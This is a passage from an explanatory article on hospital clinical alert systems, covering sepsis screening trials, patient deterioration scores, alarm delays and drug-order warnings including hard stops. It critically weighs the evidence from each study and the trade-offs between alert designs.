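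Suppose 600 patients have straightforward sepsis, with a 10% risk of death, and 400 have complicated sepsis, with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the straightforward cases and 50% of the complicated ones, and confirming does not change the risk of death.

| | Promptly confirmed | Not promptly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward cases | 480 | 120 |
| Complicated cases | 200 | 200 |
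| Deaths | 88 of 680 | 52 of 320 |
| Mortality | 12.9% | 16.3% |

Mortality is 20% lower among the confirmed patients, although the alert saved nobody. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many differences between patients, including how ill they were, so their result is stronger than this raw comparison. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which may not show that a doctor was already worried or that two nurses were off sick.

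### SCREEN: a simple rule in a randomised trial

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising who gets the alerts. The largest trial to do so is SCREEN, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, which covered 60,055 patients on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert rule was simple enough to apply by hand. The software raised an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, 22 or more breaths a minute, or reduced alertness.

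As Arabi and colleagues describe in the trial's protocol, the alert was hard to miss. The bedside nurse saw a pop-up with a request to notify the medical team, and the nurse in charge of the ward received a notification on a mobile device. A doctor who opened the patient's file had to record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. A "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and a "no" for 12. A doctor could also choose "remind me later", which brought the pop-up back the next time a doctor opened the file. Ward managers could see how many alerts staff had answered and how quickly, and received reports every two weeks.

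The researchers randomised wards, not patients. All wards began with the rule running silently, and about every two months another five began showing alerts. This design lets a hospital introduce the system everywhere, but patients with active alerts mostly come later in the trial than patients without them. In SCREEN, the later months fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The timing makes the main result hard to interpret. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients with active alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without. After adjusting for ward and period, however, the researchers found that the risk of death was 15% lower with active alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one fewer death for every 206 patients screened. The adjustment makes sense, because 11.8% of patients in the active group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with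 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the finding depends on whether the statistical model accounted for the pandemic correctly.

The response to the alerts also seems modest for such a large effect. Only 14.6% of patients in the active group had an alert. If all the benefit went to them, the system prevented about 3.3 deaths per 100 of these patients. Yet within 12 hours of an alert, only 7.6 more patients per 100 received fluids than in the silent group, and 3.9 more had a lactate test. Other changes, such as closer observation, would have to account for some of the difference in deaths.

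*Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, suggests better communication between nurses and doctors as one such change. It also reports that deaths fell in patients with and without a documented infection. Perhaps a visit from a doctor helps any patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing, whatever the cause. The same pattern would appear if care had improved generally and the adjustment had not separated that improvement from the effect of the alerts.

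Some outcomes were worse in the active group. Patients had 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of needing new dialysis or similar kidney treatment. "Code blue" calls, made when a patient collapses, also rose, though this may not reflect more cardiac arrests. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. A false sepsis alert takes up a nurse's time, and it can also put the patient at risk of a bowel infection if it leads to unnecessary antibiotics.

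### Does accuracy matter less than the response?

SCREEN varied only whether staff saw the rule's alerts, so any benefit came from how they responded. Nurses acknowledged 73% of alerts and doctors 72%. If the adjusted result is right, a crude rule can reduce deaths when a hospital trains its staff, decides who must respond and checks whether they do. An AUROC of 0.92 does not measure any of this. Wong and colleagues point out that they did not design their study to measure the Epic model's effect on mortality.

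Accuracy may still matter, because SCREEN never compared the rule with a better model. Arabi and colleagues cite a trial in two intensive care units that made such a comparison. Both groups had an electronic sepsis alert, and one group also had a machine-learning model. The in-hospital death rate in that group was 12.4 percentage points lower, and the average stay was 10.3 days instead of 13. But the trial had only 142 patients, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Two other trials in intensive care found that electronic screening made no difference, perhaps because staff there already watch patients closely.

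Accuracy also matters because false alerts can cause alert fatigue, which a trial may not reveal if it includes fortnightly reports on staff performance. A large trial that gave every ward the same response procedure and randomised which model raised the alerts would show how much the model contributes.

### Comparing deaths before and after

Most evidence on the more complex models comes from hospitals that compared deaths before and after they introduced the alerts. The University of California San Diego introduced a deep-learning model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Its alerts go to nurses, who decide whether to notify a doctor. The model labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from its training cases. A similar option could have helped the leak analysts at Marshall, who had to classify each alarm as valid or false.

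Boussina and colleagues report that nurses each received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month and left about 6% unanswered. Hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5% in the five months after the launch. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4% without the alerts. The actual rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly in only one of the two departments.

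*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) applies a similar method to Epic's model in one health system. In the four months after clinicians could see the scores, 1.21% of hospital patients died, whereas a model trained on earlier patients predicted 1.82%. Patients also received fewer antibiotics than expected (43.5% against 47.0%), which is some evidence against the worry that sepsis alerts lead to overtreatment.

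The fall in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. It equals a third of all expected hospital deaths, including those from heart attacks, cancer and injuries. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 36% to 54% of hospital deaths. If the share was similar here and the alerts helped only patients with sepsis, the alerts would have had to prevent 62% to 93% of those patients' deaths to account for the whole fall. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients or a milder season, probably explain much of it.

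### Using a nurse's reply to judge an alert

The San Diego team later added a language model to COMPOSER to reduce false alerts. In this version, COMPOSER-LLM, a risk score of 0.75 or more out of 1 still triggers an alert directly. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate program uses the symptoms to rank the possible diagnoses. The system then raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds signs of a suspected bacterial infection.

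In a live test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, this raised the share of correct alerts from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. Shashikumar and colleagues compare their results favourably with those of Epic and TREWS, but 18% of the patients in their test had sepsis, about five times the rate at Emory. If the figures count each visit once, specificity was about 89%, and at Emory's rate of sepsis only about 18% of alerts would be correct. The improvement over the original COMPOSER is more convincing, because both versions were tested on the same patients.

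Some of the remaining false alerts may still have been useful. Two clinicians from the study team reviewed the records of 50 patients who had an alert but did not develop sepsis. They agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. A doctor would probably have wanted to see those patients, even though their alerts count as false under the definition of sepsis.

A nurse's reply to an alert could capture this difference without a review of the records. COMPOSER's alert offers replies such as "No Infection Suspected", "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress" and "Will Notify MD Immediately". If nurses increasingly choose the first, the hospital has an early sign that its threshold is too low or that the model no longer suits its patients. The second identifies alerts that are correct but of little use because the patient is already under treatment.

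But the reply records the nurse's judgment, which can be wrong. Among patients who did have sepsis, Boussina and colleagues estimated that an 80-year-old man with otherwise typical characteristics would start antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse had answered "No Infection Suspected", compared with 7.7 hours if the nurse had promised to notify a doctor. Some of that gap probably arose because the cases in which nurses suspected no infection were harder to recognise. A hospital that treated every "No Infection Suspected" reply as a false alert and raised its threshold accordingly could lose warnings about the patients its staff were most likely to miss.

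## Patient deterioration scores: who receives the alert and whether it interrupts

A deterioration score estimates the risk that a ward patient will soon need intensive care or die, whether from sepsis or any other cause. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a few staff trained in critical illness who come to the bedside when called. A hospital can send high scores straight to this team, display them in the patient's record for whoever opens it, or employ staff to check each alert before passing it on.

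*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains why a hospital might alert people away from the bedside. Patients can deteriorate unnoticed even in hospitals with a response team, mostly because the call for help depends on individual ward staff. An automatic alert adds a second safeguard. If the nurse and the alert each independently missed one deteriorating patient in five, both would miss only one in 25. But they are not independent, because the score uses vital signs and assessments that the same nurse enters. When the nurse is too busy to check a patient, the score may be hours out of date.

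### Paging the response team in New Jersey

The Epic Deterioration Index combines 31 items from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review of independent tests found an average AUROC of 0.79 for the index. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested its first-generation models.

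RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, was already calculating the index when it began notifying the rapid response team on their phones of scores of 60 or more. Nahass and colleagues evaluated this change in *NEJM AI* (2026). *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a committee first checked how often the alerts fired and for which patients, and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. The committee chose to alert the response team rather than the patient's doctor or bedside nurse.

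The study covered patients at 11 hospitals who reached the threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 10,803 | 12,329 |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Evaluated by the response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the odds of death were 18% lower (an odds ratio of 0.82) after adjustment for differences between the patients. The raw figures give odds 24% lower, so part of the fall came from differences between the two groups. Applied to the earlier death rate of 23.1%, the adjusted figure gives a rate of about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients.

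That benefit is large relative to the change in care. The team evaluated about 12 more patients in every 100 than before. If those additional evaluations account for the whole benefit, more than one in four of them saved a life. The team may also have reached some patients sooner than it otherwise would have, which would make the result more plausible. Even with automatic notifications, it evaluated fewer than four in ten high-risk patients.

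Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, calls the result an association, which is more accurate than the claim by Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, that the study "proved" the effect. Pennic also writes that the absence of a surge in intensive care transfers proves that earlier visits prevent such transfers, but transfers would also have stayed level if the additional visits had made no difference to who needed intensive care.

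### The patients just below the threshold

Like the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, this comparison also reflects other changes, such as RWJBarnabas's move to Epic's record system, which it was finishing around this time. Nahass and colleagues therefore looked at patients with scores of 55 to 59, who were nearly as ill but did not trigger a notification. These patients' adjusted risk of death did not change. If better staffing or a milder winter had caused the fall in deaths among patients with scores above 60, it should have helped this group too.

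This makes the study much more convincing, but it does not rule out changes that mainly affected the sickest patients. For instance, if the hospitals had started discharging more dying patients to hospices, deaths in hospital would have fallen most among those with the highest scores, even if just as many people died. The alert may also have affected the comparison group. If the response team spent more time on patients above 60 and less on those just below, the reduced attention could have cancelled out a general improvement in care in the lower group.

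A finding of "no change" in one group also does not show that the two groups changed by different amounts. Suppose the odds ratio for scores of 55 to 59 had been 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.20. That change would not be statistically significant, but the interval includes 0.82, the odds ratio for patients with scores above 60. A direct test of the difference between the two changes would be stronger evidence.

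*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates an alert at Stanford Hospital that went to the patient's nurse and doctor when the same index reached 65. They then held a structured discussion with a checklist. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it in the same period. This makes the comparison fairer, because a patient who scores 65.2 is hardly more ill than one who scores 64.8, but only the first gets an alert. The Hospitalist reports that the study included 9,938 patients and that the alert reduced escalations of care, such as transfers to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

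Stanford's alerts were not especially accurate. In an earlier check at the hospital, alerts set at a threshold of 65 caught 20% of escalations, and 20% of the alerts were right. Even so, sending alerts to ward staff can apparently work if the hospital also tells staff what to do next.

Earlier randomised trials were less encouraging. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues of 19,116 patients, in which alerts to a nurse manager made no difference to deaths or intensive care transfers. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, which covered 571 patients, the software either sent alerts to a rapid response team or hid them. Intensive care transfers were almost the same, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without. But a trial would need roughly 2,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting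 a fall in deaths from 23.1% to 19.8%, so this smaller trial is weak evidence on whether the New Jersey result is real.

### CONCERN: a colour in the record

The CONCERN Early Warning System relies on nurses' behaviour and doesn't interrupt anyone. Nurses often notice that a patient is paler or slightly confused before the vital signs change, so they check more often and write comments in the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that colleagues rarely look at these comments. Nurses also find it hard to justify calling for help while the vital signs still look normal, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*.

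Suppose a nurse is due to check a patient every four hours but does so at 1:00, 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., and the readings are normal each time. A score based on the readings stays low, but the frequent checks suggest that the nurse is worried. CONCERN uses such patterns to calculate a risk score every hour and shows it in the patient's record as green, yellow or red.

Researchers led by Columbia University tested CONCERN in a year-long cluster-randomised trial that, like SCREEN, assigned whole hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the risk of death was over 35% lower and stays were more than half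 a day shorter.

The CONCERN trial is stronger evidence than the New Jersey study because it was randomised. But the number of units matters as well as the number of patients, because a few units with unusually ill patients could have affected the size of the result. If the admissions and units were split evenly, about 165 patients died with CONCERN and 285 without, a difference of roughly three deaths per unit over the year. The two studies cannot show which method saves more lives. The New Jersey figures include only patients who had already reached a high score, while the CONCERN figures include everyone admitted to the units, so the absolute reductions of 4.5 and 0.4 percentage points are not comparable.

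The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer unexpected transfers to intensive care among its aims, but patients in CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to be transferred. Earlier transfers may have helped the system save lives, but they also require beds. Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

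CONCERN's score depends on how often nurses check a patient, a weakness that a score based on blood tests would not have. If a ward is so short of staff that nurses check everyone less often, a deteriorating patient may look safe. Showing the score could also raise it, if a yellow score prompts a nurse to check more often and those checks push the score to red. A hospital that changes its rules on how often nurses must document would have to retest the model.

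### Kaiser Permanente: nurses who screen the alerts

*Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* describes the Advance Alert Monitor, which covers 21 Northern California hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. A remote team of nurses first reviews the records of patients the software identifies as high-risk, then passes its findings to the rapid response team at the patient's hospital.

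Kaiser introduced the programme at different hospitals at different times, so researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals that had the programme with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was about 16% lower with the programme. Counting deaths for 30 days avoids the hospice problem because it includes patients who die after leaving hospital. But Kaiser introduced the software, the remote nurses and a standard response together, so the comparison cannot show how much the screening itself contributed.

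### Which arrangement suits which work

A warning on a passive display goes unseen until someone opens the record. If someone checks every four hours, the average delay is two hours. Columbia says CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, and two hours is a small part of that. Stanford validated the Epic index on events 6 to 18 hours ahead. With six hours' notice, a two-hour delay would use up a third of the available time, which is a good reason to page someone.

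Paging suits urgent, infrequent alerts that the recipient can act on. A response team can examine the patient and start treatment, but a nurse manager may only be able to pass the message on, which might be why the 2013 trial found no benefit. A display suits slower changes, where the next useful step is for a doctor and nurse to talk. Staff do not necessarily ignore a displayed warning, as the high response rate to the TREWS icon for sepsis shows.

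Screening makes sense when there are many false alerts and a trained nurse can recognise some of them from the record. Suppose a hospital group gets 1,000 alerts a month, of which 200 are true. Screeners spend 10 minutes on each alert and dismiss half of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. A visit by the response team takes 30 minutes.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Page the team directly | Screen first |
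|---|---|---|
| Visits by the response team | 1,000 | 590 |
| Share of visits to patients who need one | 20% | 32% |
| Ill patients dismissed by a screener | 0 | 10 |
| Staff time for screening and visits | 500 hours | 462 hours |

Screening saves little time overall in this example. It mainly spares the response team 410 trips, but the team never receives the alerts for ten ill patients. Screening would be safer than direct paging if fatigue from direct paging led the team to ignore more than ten true alerts. Screening is easier to staff in a large group like Kaiser, where one remote team can cover many hospitals, than in a single hospital with a few alerts a day.

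A screener who cannot see the patient may also have too much influence, as the leak analysts did at Marshall. A remote nurse needs to be able to report that the record is inconclusive and that someone should look at the patient.

### Suppression rules and short delays

RWJBarnabas also limited the number of pages by withholding some notifications. Pennic reports that the system does not notify staff if the patient is already in intensive care or is receiving comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. A page would rarely lead to anything new in either case. The system also sends no notification if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

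That last rule is riskier, because a sepsis alert can suppress a later warning about something else. If a nurse correctly dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient starts to bleed internally two hours later, the response team might get no page for another four hours. RWJBarnabas plans to track how fast scores rise so it can catch some patients before their scores reach 60. It could use the same measure to end a suppression period early.

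Bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a reading such as blood oxygen leaves its normal range, allow a much shorter delay. Many low readings last only seconds, for example when a child moves and shifts the sensor. A monitor can delay its alarm in case the reading recovers, with shorter delays for lower readings. One children's hospital used delays of 60 seconds for an oxygen saturation of 80–89%, 30 seconds for 70–79% and 15 seconds for 60–69%. If nine in ten dips to 80–89% recovered within a minute, the 60-second delay would remove 90% of those alarms and postpone the rest by only a minute.

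*Mitigating alarm fatigue and improving the bedside* tested delays of this kind, together with other changes to the alarm conditions, in a children's intensive care unit and a cardiac ward. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% on the cardiac ward, and the reduction lasted at least two years. Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and cardiac arrest calls did not increase. Nurses reported fewer alarms that needed no action, though families tended to report hearing more alarms and sleeping less, perhaps because the pandemic had changed which patients were on the wards.

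The evidence that the delays are safe is weaker than the evidence that they reduce alarms. Each measurement period lasted four weeks and covered about 2,000 patient-days, too few to detect a small rise in a rare event like cardiac arrest. Even if a period had no arrests, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5 per 1,000 patient-days. But a delay of at most a minute leaves much less time for harm than a six-hour suppression rule, and the alarm still sounds if the patient has not recovered by the end of it.

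## Drug-order warnings: what happens when the override is taken away

Unlike a deterioration alert, which notifies staff about a patient they may not be watching, a drug-order alert appears when a doctor is about to sign a prescription. The hospital can therefore block the order instead of only warning the doctor.

### What the doctor sees

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system looks it up in a database and compares the entry with the patient's record. It raises an alert if the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug or a related one, if the patient takes another drug that interacts with it, or if the dose is outside the usual range.

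These rules are crude, so many alerts flag safe orders. A record may still list a childhood penicillin allergy even though the patient has since taken amoxicillin, a related drug, without trouble. An interaction rule may fire even if the doctor has already lowered the dose of one of the drugs.

*Reducing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) describes a typical display. The alerts popped up in a new window when the doctor tried to sign a batch of orders, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. If one drug set off several alerts, they appeared together with an "Override" button. They were all in the same font and colour, so a warning about a dangerous interaction looked just like one about a duplicate order.

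### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. For allergy alerts, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find override rates above 90%.

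There is no comparable average for how many overrides were appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The studies covered different alerts, and reviewers judging an override may also disagree about what the doctor should have done.

The override rate depends on how researchers measure it. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance in two ways. Counting clicks in the pop-up gave acceptance rates of 18%, 26% and 40%. Checking the patient's chart for a later change to the prescription gave 47%, 41% and 66%. Some doctors evidently dismissed the alert but later followed its advice, for example by reducing the dose.

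The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings can be misleading in the other direction. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but a study that Hussain and colleagues cite found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

### A trial of a near-hard stop

If doctors dismiss most alerts, an obvious remedy is to make dismissal difficult. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert close to a hard stop in a randomised trial published in 2010.

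The alert covered two drugs: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that had been shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a hard stop. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the pair, but some kept prescribing the two together.

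*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which from August 2006 randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the new alert or the usual phone calls. The alert blocked the order. To get past it, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

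A response counted as desired if the drug was not reordered within ten minutes. For the control group, the software recorded when an alert would have fired.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, shown or hidden | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Desired response | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The alert clearly changed what clinicians ordered, though the ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference. A clinician who reordered the drug after 11 minutes counted as a success, while one in the control group who changed the order an hour later, after a pharmacist's call, may have counted as a failure. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

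The team checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The university's ethics board judged this serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it seemed so obvious that the control group would be worse off.

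Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the alert "actually hurt people". The patients' records support Penn Medicine's account, since they showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But four of the 52 patients, or one in 13, had delays, and in a longer trial a delay might have harmed someone.

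Strom and Schinnar conclude that hospitals should test such alerts as they would a new drug, because a sensible alert can still have side effects. They do not conclude that this alert did more harm than good, which would have required counting how many patients bled after taking both drugs. The ethics board could see the four delays but not any bleeding the alert had prevented.

### Why a good rule failed a few patients

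The rule applied whenever a patient was getting both drugs, regardless of the reason. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received the pair, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

Whether a hard stop is worthwhile depends on how common such patients are and how quickly the override route works for them. Let *q* be the share of blocked orders that patients really need, and *r* the share of those needed orders that get through in time. Let *B* be the average harm prevented by blocking an unnecessary order, and *D* the average harm of delaying a needed one. Compared with letting every order through, the hard stop does more good than harm when

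(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × (1 − *r*) × *D*.

Suppose 10% of the blocked orders are necessary. If none of them gets through in time, the hard stop is worthwhile only if a delay is less than 9 times as harmful as an unnecessary order. If the override route gets 80% of them through in time, the limit rises to 45 times. A hospital can therefore make a hard stop much safer without changing the rule by making sure a pharmacist answers the phone.

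The wording of Strom's alert probably made the override route less useful. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic for a patient read that they should contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic read only that they should stop the antibiotic, after which the order would go through. That advice was wrong for a patient who needed both drugs, and two of the four delays involved warfarin.

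### Between a passive note and a hard stop

Hospitals can save the strongest alerts for the most dangerous orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study, reports how many flagged prescriptions a three-tier system stopped at one specialist hospital.

| Tier | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
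| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The tiers covered different problems, so stronger alerts do not explain all of the differences between them. The table also does not show how many of the stopped prescriptions were wrong. But 99 in 100 reminders changed nothing, which gives the hospital good reason to ask why it shows them at all. The study recommends the mandatory tier for drugs that a patient must not have, the warning tier for doses, and the reminder tier for low-risk problems.

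Hussain and colleagues compared several warning designs, excluding hard stops, across 22 studies that had checked patients' charts. Neither sorting warnings into tiers nor requiring a reason for overriding them seemed to make prescribers accept more advice. A required reason leaves a record for later review, but the "will monitor" figures suggest that the record is unreliable.

Matching alerts to roles was the only design that seemed to help, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, who then advises the doctor. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors may take advice better from a tactful colleague, who can also judge whether the advice is relevant. However, alerts went to pharmacists in only four of the 22 studies, and these dealt with topics such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney disease. Doctors may simply find advice on those topics more useful.

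Other evidence also supports showing alerts to pharmacists. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, includes a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results. Patients received a drug they should have avoided, or the wrong dose, in 33% of cases with the alerts and 49% without. In a before-and-after study in the same review, pharmacies dispensed eight dangerous drug pairs 31% less often after the alerts began.

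Rerouting alerts to pharmacists has limits, because pharmacists get tired of alerts too. Zhao, Schneider and Decker (2026), in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts in an Ambulatory Pharmacy*, studied alerts that pharmacists had overridden. Alerts can also fire too early when doctors and pharmacists share a task. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines, but could fire before the pharmacists had finished their part.

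Requiring a second person's approval is a stronger measure because the order can't go ahead until that person agrees. Strom's trial suggests that this can cause delays. After the trial, the two hospitals continued to have pharmacists phone doctors to discuss orders without blocking them.

### Bad alerts or careless doctors?

For interaction alerts as a whole, there is good evidence that doctors override so many because most are useless. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, had pharmacists review more than 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 harmed a patient, or about one in 186. Under the rule for setting alert thresholds, alerting on every potential interaction makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 185 times as bad as a false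 alert. Some of the other interactions may have been harmless only because staff took precautions, but an override rate of 80% still looks low compared with the share of interactions that did no harm.

Two of the five hospitals introduced alerts with their new record systems, and three did not. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found a similar result across eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing somewhat, but the odds of the harm they targeted were only 14% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% lower to 34% higher.

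*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more positive. Almost all of its 69 studies found better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. But it covers many kinds of alert, including ones on doses and laboratory results, and it accepts before-and-after studies. Doctors can also do harm by following an alert, not only by overriding it. The paper mentions one that shortened antibiotic treatment around heart surgery, after which wound infections rose.

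The evidence that doctors override warnings wrongly is stronger for particular alerts. More than half of the orders that Strom's alert blocked never went through, and the team found only four patients who had gone without a needed drug. Many of the orders were therefore probably avoidable, yet clinicians in the control group kept placing similar ones despite pharmacists' calls. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia in 2024 and 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said they skimmed alerts or didn't notice them at all, and thought this could make them miss something important.

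Comparing how often doctors override the same alert for different patients can help separate judgement from habit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. If doctors had been dismissing the alerts unread, the two rates would have been similar. Those who overrode alerts for previous users may still have been too confident, because these drugs can cause bleeding even in patients who have taken them safely before.

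### Removing the alerts that do not help

If doctors ignore useful alerts because they see too many useless ones, removing the useless ones should make prescribing safer. Researchers led by Amsterdam UMC tested this in a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched at different times to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of these combinations after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports that monitoring improved when staff could not avoid a combination and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

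This trial is the best evidence for pruning alerts, because it measured what patients received as well as how many alerts doctors saw. But four of the nine units had shown no interaction alerts before the trial, so in those units it tested the effect of adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

A hospital can start pruning alerts with a small project. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* describes how one nurse trained in information systems led the work at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, with help from a doctor and a design specialist. They began with four of the alerts that interrupted nurses most often, which were not limited to drug orders. They shortened the text, moved alerts to a more useful moment or replaced them with a passive display, and watched nurses try the new versions.

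| Six months | Interruptive alerts | Nurses acted on |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2022 | 532,265 | 7.9% |
| July–December 2022 | 308,846 | 16.0% |

Alerts fell by 42%, but the number that nurses acted on rose from about 42,000 to 49,000. The work took roughly 74 hours and, assuming eight seconds per alert, saved nurses 83 hours a month. The team compared outcomes for three alerts that had suitable data, but could not measure every outcome the alerts might affect. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that nurses' workload fell than that safety was unchanged.

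Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts by predicting which ones doctors will override and hiding them. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* cites a model by Lee and colleagues that predicted overrides with 91–96% accuracy. Those figures are less impressive where doctors override 90% of alerts, because a program that always predicts an override would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy is also the wrong goal. If doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts and 100 of those overrides are mistakes, a perfectly accurate model would hide all 800, including the 100 alerts that doctors most needed to reconsider.

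Other systems look for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested one of these, MedGuard, on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. But accepting an alert could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which does not change what the patient takes.

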